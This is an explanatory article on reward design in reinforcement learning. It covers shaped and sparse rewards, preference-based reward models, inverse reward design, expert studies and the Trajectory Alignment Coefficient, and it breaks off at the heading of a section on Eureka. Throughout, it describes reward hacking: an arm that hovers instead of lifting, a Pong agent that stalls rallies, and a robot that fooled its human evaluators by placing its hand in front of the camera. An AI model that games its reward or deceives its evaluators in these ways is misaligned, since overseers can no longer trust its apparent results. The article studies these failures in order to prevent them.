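# Reward design for reinforcement learning with human preferences and language-model-written rewards

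## Reward functions, preferences and the design loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that research environments usually come with a reward function, but in many practical uses somebody has to invent one. This work is called reward design. People have long written reward functions by hand or fitted them to human judgments. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write them as code and revise the code based on how the trained agents behave.

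Reward design is hard because an agent learns whatever its reward function pays for, and that may differ from what the designer meant.

### Lifting a cube

Suppose a simulated robot arm is learning to lift a cube off a table. At each time step, the state includes the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the gripper and the cube. The agent chooses an action, such as a small turn of each joint. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function returns a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network whose weights change during training. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in all or part of an episode is a trajectory.

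The total reward along a trajectory is its return. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps into the trajectory by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number such as 0.99. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the arm to approach the cube. In this invented example, the arm receives a reward of 1 for each step it is near the cube, for up to 200 steps, and a single reward of 50 for lifting the cube, which ends the episode. The arm's first move brings the gripper near the cube, and rewards are not discounted. An arm that lifts the cube at step 60 receives 60 for being near it and 50 for the lift, a total of 110. An arm that hovers beside the cube and never touches it receives 200, so the trained agent hovers.

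When the agent lifts the cube, it gives up all the reward it would have received by waiting, so any lift before step 150 yields less than hovering. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the gap to about 87 for hovering and 73 for lifting. A bonus of 500 would make lifting yield more than hovering, but a lift at step 150 would still yield more than one at step 60, so an agent able to keep track of time would have reason to delay.

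This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. It requires no programming error or intent to cheat, since the hovering arm maximises exactly the function the designer wrote. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two similar cases. An agent that is learning to ride a bicycle to a distant goal and gets extra reward for staying balanced may learn to ride in circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall. A soccer robot that gets extra reward for reaching the ball may touch it repeatedly instead of trying to score.

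### The reward design problem

The hovering arm has a return of 200 and has never lifted a cube, so the return is a poor guide to whether the reward function was any good. (Doubling every number in the function would double the return and leave the behaviour as it was.) A designer needs a separate measure. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, drew this distinction by setting the reward that drives an agent's learning apart from the fitness by which somebody outside judges the result. In the notation that later work uses, the reward design problem is to find

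R∗ = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))]

R is a candidate reward function. A is the training procedure, which includes the learning algorithm and its settings, the environment and the amount of practice. A(R) is the policy that training under R produces. F is the designer's measure of that policy, a single number called fitness, or benchmark score if it comes from a published benchmark. For the cube, F could be the share of test episodes in which the arm lifts and holds it, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. E is the average over chance, since two training runs under the same reward can produce different policies. "Argmax" selects the R with the highest average F, and R∗ is that reward function.

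Under this formula, evaluating each candidate reward function requires a full training run, which takes a lot of computation. The best reward function also depends on the learning algorithm A, so one that suits one algorithm may suit another badly.

Singh and colleagues showed that the best reward can differ from F, using a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every time step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They trained agents under 3,240 reward functions, each assigning fixed numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best function gave a reward of −0.05 per step when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. It thus penalised thirst, although thirst did not directly affect the fitness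 measure. Every function that beat the best hunger-only function did the same. Fitness peaked when the two penalties differed by 0.04 and fell when the difference was too large. Some rewards produced agents that were seldom thirsty but had low fitness. Such an exhaustive search is possible only because the world is so small, but it showed that a good reward can look quite unlike the goal, which is why rewards need to be designed.

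The formula takes F as given, but F is only a stand-in for the task objective, the behaviour that the designer actually wants. A success rate for the cube counts lifts but doesn't measure whether the arm jerks, crushes the cube or sweeps a cup off the table on the way, which most people would want included. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for automated reward design, reports policies that scored highly through unnatural or even harmful behaviour. A perfect solution to the reward design problem would give the best policy under F, but the designer might still dislike it. Reward hacking can thus happen with respect to F as well as R.

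### Sparse and shaped rewards

A reward given only when the arm lifts the cube is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and may go through thousands of episodes without a single lift. As long as every attempt earns zero, the algorithm has no basis for favouring one over another. Yu and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to replace the yes-or-no reward with one that grows as the distance to the goal shrinks. A reward that gives credit for partial progress is called a shaped reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which presents an early system in which a language model writes the reward, defines reward design as finding a shaped substitute for a true reward that is hard to optimise directly.

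The sparse reward accurately expresses the goal, but the agent may learn nothing from it. The shaped reward speeds up learning, but the agent can pursue any of its terms instead of the goal, as the hovering arm does.

There is one form of shaping for which a theorem rules this out. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, higher for states closer to the goal. On every move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives, on top of the original reward,

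γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape over the states, with the agent earning the discounted change in height. If the potential in the cube task is 1 near the cube and 0 elsewhere, again without discounting, the agent earns 1 for approaching, loses 1 for backing away and earns nothing for staying put. An agent that hovers near the cube for 200 steps earns a total of 1, while one that lifts the cube earns 51, whether it does so at step 60 or step 150.

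Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. When the shaping terms are summed along a trajectory, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The agent cannot change where it starts, so if the last term is the same for every trajectory, or discounting shrinks it to zero, shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and preserves their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward of any other form can change which policy is best, unless one assumes more about the environment. They traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

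The theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if that reward was wrong, shaping keeps the mistake. It also doesn't cover how fast an agent finds that policy. Wiewiora proved that for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state, shaping has the same effect as starting those estimates at the potential, and he warned that a badly chosen potential can make learning worse. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed over ordinary shaping, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. That may be more useful in practice, since designers spend a good deal of time tuning the scales.

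### Learning a reward from comparisons

Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula. Most people could watch two backflips and pick the better one, but few could write a reward function for a good backflip. A judgment that one trajectory or output is better than another is called a preference, or comparison.

To get from comparisons to rewards one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are the returns G₁ and G₂ of two trajectories, then

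P(first preferred) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

Returns of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the first. Equal returns give 0.5, and returns of 5 and 2 give 0.95. Only the difference matters, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, and comparisons can never show whether a reward is high in absolute terms. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, as the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

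Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to find a reward function under which the human choices were likely. A neural network fitted this way is called a reward model. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the human's choice, and training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the trajectory with a return of 3 and 1.31 if they chose the other.

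Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this method to deep reinforcement learning, where the policies are large neural networks that need far more practice than any person could watch. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised, learning to maximise the reward predicted by the current reward model. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of this practice and said which was better, or that they were equal or impossible to compare. The reward model trained on the answers collected so far. The team actually trained several reward models at once and showed people the pairs on which those models disagreed most. They also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

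Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task, without access to the true reward, nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated control tasks, most of them involving robots. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm trained on the real score, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car and so shaped the reward unintentionally. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run.

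The best-known result is a backflip, which a simulated one-legged robot learned from about 900 comparisons in under an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post announcing the work, compares this with a reward function that the team took two hours to write, which produced a much less elegant backflip. The researchers judged the elegance themselves and had also supplied the comparisons, so the contrast is more an illustration than a measurement.

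An agent can also hack a reward model. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated rather than human answers. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies of repeated moves. The model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and had captured only part of what mattered, so the team concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. Human evaluators can be fooled as well. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it merely appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. Adding thick white lines to the picture made depth easier to judge and solved that particular case.

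### Reward models and rewards as code

Yu and colleagues, among others, use "reward model" for any reward function, including a handwritten one. Here it means a network trained on human judgments, not a reward written as code.

The difference matters most when something goes wrong. OpenAI's handwritten backflip reward is a few lines of Python that multiply a term for rolling backwards by a factor that depends mostly on height. Anyone who reads it can see what it rewards, and can change the weight on height and train again. Ma and colleagues give a longer example for turning an object in a robot hand, with a term for rotation, a term for the distance between fingertips and object, and a penalty for spinning too fast, each with its own weight. Such a program can also report each term separately during training. If a robot arm hovered near an object without lifting it, the designer would see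 the nearness term rise while the lifting term stayed at zero.

A reward model can't be read the way reward code can. Its millions of weights have no individual meaning, so finding out what it rewards requires trying it on trajectories. However, it can capture a quality that people recognise but cannot define. Code is limited to quantities that somebody knows how to compute from the variables the simulator exposes, which is easy for distances and speeds but hard for the gracefulness of a movement.

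### The loop and its feedback

The first version of a reward function seldom works, no matter who writes the code. In iterative reward design, the designer proposes a reward, trains a policy, looks at the behaviour, revises the reward and repeats. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the automated form of this process into five stages, which cover most published methods.

1. Generate. A language model receives a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code, and writes one or more candidate rewards. The researchers withhold the reference reward, the handwritten function that came with the environment. From the second round on, the model can also receive the results of earlier rounds, in some methods as an experience summary, a condensed account of what earlier rewards did in training.
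2. Verify. Cheap checks remove bad candidates before training. The simplest is whether the code runs. A method named CARD also keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and checks that a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. The hovering reward would fail that check at once, with 110 for the lift and 200 for the hover.
3. Train. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy under each surviving candidate, either from scratch or starting from an earlier policy.
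4. Evaluate. The method gathers evidence about how each policy behaves.
5. Select. The method keeps the best candidate, or a group of good ones, as the starting point for the next round.

Training takes most of the computing. Five rounds of ten candidates, each trained for a million simulated steps, take 50 million steps in total. Verification can save only some of this, because a reward function can run without errors and still fail to produce a useful policy. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, all eight candidates passed the checks, but the policies trained on them ranged from one that succeeded 89 per cent of the time to one that never succeeded.

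The evidence in the fourth stage comes through feedback channels. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also uses this term, and its two channels are human preferences and demonstrations. The table lists the main channels, with invented examples for the cube.

| Feedback channel | Example for the cube task |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The arm lifts and holds the cube in 4 of 10 test episodes |
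| Training statistics | The nearness term rises early; the lifting term stays at zero |
| Trajectories | The positions of gripper and cube at every step of a run |
| Human comparison | A person prefers the clip in which the cube leaves the table |
| Human comment | "It drops the cube straight away. Pay more for holding on." |
| Human demonstration | A person steers the arm through a successful lift |
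| Verdict of another model | A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, looks at frames from a run and rates it 3 out of 5 |

A reward design method is supervised if it uses the benchmark score during its search and unsupervised if it does not. This matters when comparing results, because a supervised method searches with the same measure that is later used to evaluate it. Outside a benchmark there may be no such score, and the designer has to rely on people or other models.

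The channels also provide different information. A score or a comparison can rank candidates, but a score of 0.4 doesn't show what to change, so Ma and colleagues add training statistics to the score. A written comment, such as a request to increase the reward for holding on, shows the model what to revise but not which of two candidates to keep.

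## Experts writing rewards by hand

Most handwritten reward functions are designed by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward function this way. The reference rewards in benchmarks are also handwritten, so weaknesses in this process affect the standard used to evaluate automated methods.

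### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues used the hunger-and-thirst grid of Singh and colleagues, in which a thirsty agent cannot eat and fitness is the number of steps without hunger. At each of the 200 steps in an episode, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks.

A reward function for this world is four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is therefore the fitness measure.

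The team let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and discarded combinations that clearly rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents under each one with Q-learning. They then repeated this with other values of the discount factor and the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates.

Which rewards produced the highest fitness depended on the setting, and the rankings from different settings were barely related. The team compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones, and got values between 0.04 and 0.12. For example, over 1,000 runs, agents trained under the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] collected an average total fitness of about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99.

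Some of this is expected, because changing the discount factor changes what the agent maximises and so can change which policy is best. The learning rate has no such effect, yet varying it gave a tau of only 0.11.

Changing the algorithm had similar results. The team used 107 expert-written reward functions, all correct in easy layouts of the grid, and trained agents with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Under the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the DDQN algorithm reached a total fitness of 232,055 over 5,000 episodes, while A2C reached 107, which means it never learned the task. Thirty further runs brought the averages to about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap was real but chance had exaggerated it. With only ten runs per reward, chance probably also shuffled the rankings and pushed tau towards zero. The team repeated only selected comparisons with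 more runs.

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it outperforms another reward under the algorithm and settings its designer used, but does worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Overfitting makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly, because a reward tuned on one algorithm favors that algorithm. They advise researchers to evaluate algorithms with a fixed reward that defines the task, and to train with a separate reward that they can tune for each algorithm.

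### Thirty experts and a small grid

The team then watched 30 people design rewards for the same grid. All had worked with reinforcement learning in research or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, and then submitted their best combination. Those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a bonus. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

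To test whether a submitted reward was valid, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under it directly, without training an agent, and checked whether that policy achieved the same fitness as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the experts, or 53 per cent, submitted a reward whose best policy falls short of the task in some layouts. A better learning algorithm could not have fixed this, because the fault was in the rewards themselves.

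The transcripts suggest how this happened. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should earn 1, that being both is worst and should earn −1, and that being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger. The participant's reward was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

An agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so this reward can lead to bad behaviour even though it seems sensible as a ranking of single moments. If food and water are nine steps apart, the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. An agent that stays there and keeps drinking gets 0.3 on most steps, or about 0.18 on average if thirst returns for one step in eleven. An agent that walks to the food without getting thirsty gets 2.7 on the way, about 10 for eating until thirst returns, and −9 for walking back thirsty, which is 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On six trips out of ten, it would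 get thirsty before reaching the food.

Of the 30 experts, 83 per cent weighed how good each state was in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Of the participants, 97 per cent also shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1].

The study's other main figure is weaker. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) overfitted. The team counted a reward as overfitted if, under any of three standard algorithms, another reward that the same person had tried beat it by at least 20,000 in total fitness. Over 5,000 episodes, that margin is only four steps out of 200 per episode. The team also didn't test the rewards with each participant's own algorithm and settings, so it didn't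 establish that the submitted reward had ever done better under them. Some of the 15 may just have chosen badly. One tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and then submitted one that scored 1,031.

Most of the participants were students who had an hour, and professionals with more time might do better. But the participants had to choose only four numbers, and they knew exactly how the team would measure fitness.

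### The written reward as evidence

The experts' rewards were much more reliable when food and water were close together than when they were far apart. A designer who tests a reward in a few situations has good reason to trust it there, but less reason to trust it elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had earlier turned this idea into a method, in which a robot treats the written reward as evidence about the reward its designer intended, given the environment the designer had in mind.

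In their example, a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer tests it on a map with dirt, grass and a target, and writes a reward that works well there. Later the robot encounters lava, which the designer never considered. If the reward gives lava a weight of zero, a robot that optimizes this reward exactly as written drives straight through the lava.

In the mathematics, φ(ξ) is a list of features of a trajectory ξ, such as the number of steps on each type of terrain. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and the reward for a trajectory is w·φ(ξ), each feature multiplied by its weight and the results added up. The designer has true weights w∗ in mind but writes down w̃. The probability of writing w̃ is

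P(w̃ | w∗, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w∗·φ(ξ)])

M̃ is the training environment, and E is the average over the trajectories that a robot following w̃ would produce there. The designer is thus more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training scores higher under the true reward. The parameter β represents the designer's skill. At β = 0, the designer writes rewards at random. At β = 1, the designer is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write a reward that leads to behaviour worth 5 under the true reward as one that leads to behaviour worth 3.

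By Bayes' rule, the probability that w∗ is the true reward, given the written one, is proportional to the likelihood above times the prior probability of w∗. This is hard to calculate exactly, because the likelihood has to add up to 1 over every reward the designer might have written, which requires solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it. In one version, the robot calculates as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training.

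Two possible true rewards might agree about dirt, grass and the target, but give lava weights of 0 and −10. The training map has no lava, so any behaviour on it scores the same under both. The written reward is therefore equally likely under each, and is no evidence for one over the other. It does provide information about grass, because the training map has grass and a different grass weight could have led to a different route.

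Uncertainty does not make a robot cautious by itself. Say the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, every step costs 1, and it can take either a five-step route with one step in lava or a nine-step detour. On average the lava weight is zero, so the short route scores −5 and the detour −9, and a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead:

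ξ∗ = argmax over ξ of min over w of w·φ(ξ)

The robot scores each trajectory by the lowest value it gets under any of the plausible rewards, then chooses the trajectory with the highest score. The short route now scores −15 and the detour still scores −9, so the robot takes the detour. The same reasoning applies to anything absent from training, so the method makes the robot cautious in new environments generally.

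The team tested this on grid maps with 5 per cent lava and measured how often the robot entered it. A cautious robot, which used inverse reward design, entered lava less often than a literal robot, which took the written reward at face value. This held when the robot had a ready-made indicator for lava, and also when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. In a test of reward hacking, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain in training but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the target. The cautious robot preferred squares that both sensors identified as the target. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference, because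 the written reward now applied to the classifier's output and was no longer a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

The robot is indiscriminately cautious and would avoid a giant pot of gold, an example from the paper, as readily as it avoids lava. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. No people wrote rewards in these experiments. The formula assumes that designers make random errors around a good choice, but Booth and colleagues found that many of their experts made the same mistake. A reward for standing by the water does not work in training, so a robot that interprets it by this formula would draw the wrong conclusion about what the designer wanted.

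### Searching for the situation that breaks a reward

Caution helps a robot that is already at work, but it would be more useful to find out about the lava during development, while the designer is still available. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) extended inverse reward design into a loop in which software chooses the next environment for the designer to examine.

The designer first writes a reward that works in a few environments. The software uses the likelihood above to estimate which true rewards are plausible. For each of a sample of other environments, it then estimates how much a revised reward from the designer would narrow down the possibilities. It presents the environment with the largest expected gain, the designer revises the reward, and the cycle repeats. The designer can write one reward for all the environments so far or a separate one for the new environment.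 Earlier work had found separate rewards less of a burden.

Most plausible rewards make a car drive similarly on an empty road, so revising the reward there would reveal little. An environment is informative if the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour in it, and the current reward often goes wrong in such environments. In one case, the software picked a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, and the car crashed there.

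He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. With simulated designers, choosing informative environments led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded roads.

They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After ten minutes to get used to the features, each expert designed rewards over four rounds under each of the three ways of choosing environments. The experts shared no single true reward, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the information-seeking method led to the fewest violations on average in environments kept aside for testing.

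The experts also rated how well the car behaved under their current reward in each proposed environment. In several of the cases they rated worst, the car violated none of the seven criteria, though in some of these it narrowly avoided a collision. An engineer who looked only for collisions and similar violations would have missed these cases, even though the experts wanted to fix them.

The study is small, and its participants came from the researchers' own university. The method also has to solve a planning problem for every combination of plausible reward and candidate environment. That was feasible for a simple car model with known physics, but it would not be if each combination needed a full reinforcement learning run. He and Dragan leave that problem open.

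### Checking a reward against a ranking

All the methods so far require a person or program to work out what an agent would do under a reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a check that skips this step, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks trajectories from best to worst. The designer calculates each trajectory's return under a candidate reward, ranks the trajectories by return, and measures how well the two rankings agree. No agent has to train on the candidate, so the designer can change a weight and see the new score at once.

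The measure of agreement is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the formula reduces to the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

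Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a risky car that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. From highest return to lowest, the order is safe trip, risky car, parked car, crash. Most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, so they would rank the parked car above the risky one. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the designer set the return for a crash below −90, the risky car would fall below the parked one and the coefficient would rise to 1.

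If the risky car's return equaled the parked car's, that pair would tie, and the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of starting states. Rewards that differ only in these ways have the same best policies, so they should get the same score.

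The team tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the four-by-four hunger-and-thirst grid. Participants saw pairs of ready-made reward functions, mostly taken or adapted from those that experts had written for Booth and colleagues, and had to choose the one that better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each participant worked under three conditions. When they saw only the reward functions and the ranked trajectories, they picked the reward that produced the better policy 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 per cent when a chart of the two rankings was added. Their workload, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the coefficient and chart. They also took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction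 for multiple tests, and the times exclude ranking the trajectories.

Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners tuned the reward for Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags. The reward has eight weights, and their default values differ widely. Participants could watch 15 pairs of clips with a domain expert's choices marked. Each time they changed the weights, they saw the return of both clips in every pair, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

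The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards. Agents trained on rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other group, and that first group also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. The groups had only five and six people, so one person's result can change these averages a lot. The 20 per cent average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what you get when one participant's reward always works and the other four never do, and a second reward that always worked would have doubled it.

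The coefficient's benefit is surprising because participants without it already had the returns and could have counted the agreements themselves. Having the count as a single number may have made it easier to tell whether a change was an improvement. Participants still changed the weights almost as often with the coefficient (44 times on average) as without it (50 times).

### Training a reward on the coefficient

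The 2026 paper goes on to let a computer do the tuning. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this, because it changes only when two trajectories swap places. A small change in a weight usually leaves it exactly where it was, so a training algorithm has no indication of which way to go. Muslimani and colleagues replace the count with a smooth version, which they call Soft-TAC:

average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

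G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories in a pair, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the person preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α determines how steeply. When α is very large, each pair contributes almost 1 if the returns agree with the person's preference and almost −1 if they disagree, so the average approaches the original coefficient. Training minimises 1 minus this average.

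Reward models are usually fitted to comparisons with cross-entropy, the logarithmic penalty of the Bradley–Terry method. It differs from Soft-TAC mainly in how it treats pairs that the model gets badly wrong. If the returns differ by 5 in the wrong direction, the cross-entropy penalty is about 5, and if they differ by 10, it is about 10. The Soft-TAC penalty with α = 1 is almost 2 in both cases and can never exceed 2. Cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing the model to match the labels on these pairs, while Soft-TAC has little effect on them. The weaker push helps if the person made a mistake or judged by something the model has no access to, but if the label was right, the model may never correct its error.

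Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for very large α, wrong labels do not change which reward is best under Soft-TAC if every label is more likely to be right than wrong. In practice, α is finite and labels are limited, so the experiments matter more than this proof.

On Lunar Lander, with 148 labelled pairs, agents landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time using rewards trained with Soft-TAC and 50 per cent using rewards trained with cross-entropy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents trained on the default handwritten reward landed every time. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two methods scored about the same (1,011 and 991), while training on the true reward, also handwritten, gave 2,540. On Reacher, a simulated arm, Soft-TAC did somewhat better than cross-entropy, but both again scored far below agents trained on the true reward.

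Cross-entropy and Soft-TAC differed most clearly in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers compared pairs of laps, labelled the faster lap in each pair as better, and used the labels to learn a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. Cross-entropy learned a weight of 0.5 and Soft-TAC a weight of 7.0, compared with a default of 1.0. The average best lap took 277.7 seconds with cross-entropy, 276.0 with the default and 270.7 with Soft-TAC. With cross-entropy, the weight stopped growing once the pairs the model got wrong pushed it down as strongly as the pairs it got right pushed it up.

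They also trained aggressive and timid drivers, using 118 comparisons based on signs such as collisions and overtaking. The aggressive Soft-TAC driver overtook, collided and left the track more often than the timid one. But it didn't attempt significantly more overtakes than a driver trained on the default reward, so part of what it learned was to drive less carefully.

### Rankings that miss the failure

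The coefficient can only be as good as the ranking behind it. In the 2025 study, the researchers ranked the 12 trajectories by fitness instead of asking a person to rank them. They later used the same measure to judge whether a participant had chosen well, so the coefficient partly revealed which choices would be judged good. The 93 per cent result shows that practitioners can make good use of a reliable ranking, but not how they would fare with a real expert who is inconsistent or has overlooked something. In the Lunar Lander study, one of the researchers labelled the pairs by hand. This is more realistic, but the labels still reflect the judgment of one person, who knew the study's purpose.

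The choice of trajectories is a more serious problem, as the hovering robot arm from the previous section shows. The arm earned 1 for each step near the cube and 50 for lifting it. Suppose a person ranks four trajectories from best to worst: one where the arm lifts the cube at step 60 (a return of 110), one where it stays near the cube for 40 steps and then drifts away (40), one where it stays for ten steps (10), and one where it never gets near the cube (0). The returns fall in the same order, so all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1. An agent trained on this reward will still hover for 200 steps and never lift the cube.

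Adding the 200-step hover to the set creates one disagreement. The person ranks it below the lift, but its return of 200 puts it above. The other nine of the ten pairs agree, so the coefficient is 0.8, which still looks good. But the formula weights every pair equally, while the agent will pursue the highest return, which here belongs to the hover, the one trajectory the reward ranks incorrectly.

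Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories of different kinds. They also found that scores based on 12 trajectories ordered the candidate rewards much as scores based on 1,200 did, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.83, or 0.93 with 25 trajectories. This shows that a small sample can stand in for a larger one from the same source, but neither will include a type of behaviour that the source lacks. According to the appendix, the trajectories came from agents partly trained on the fitness measure, with food and water fixed in adjacent corners, though the main text mentions agents trained on different rewards. Adjacent corners are the easy layout, in which 25 of the 30 expert rewards had been valid, so a high score there is weak evidence of how a reward would perform with opposite corners.

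Reward models have the same weakness. In *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can have a low error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy gets much less true reward than the best policy would. This happens mainly because an agent, as it improves, starts to behave in ways that the data did not cover.

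A designer could guard against this by training an agent on the candidate reward and adding its trajectories to the ranking. In the cube example, that would reveal the hover immediately. But it would also require the training run that the coefficient was meant to avoid, and somebody would have to rank the new trajectories after each revision.

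## Eureka: a language model writes the reward and a task score selects it

Unlike the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which saves training runs, Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) uses many of them. A language model writes 16 reward programs at a time, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program that executes. The program whose policy gets the best task score becomes the starting point for the next 16. This method requires someone to supply the task score but not to rank trajectories.

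### A language model as the reward

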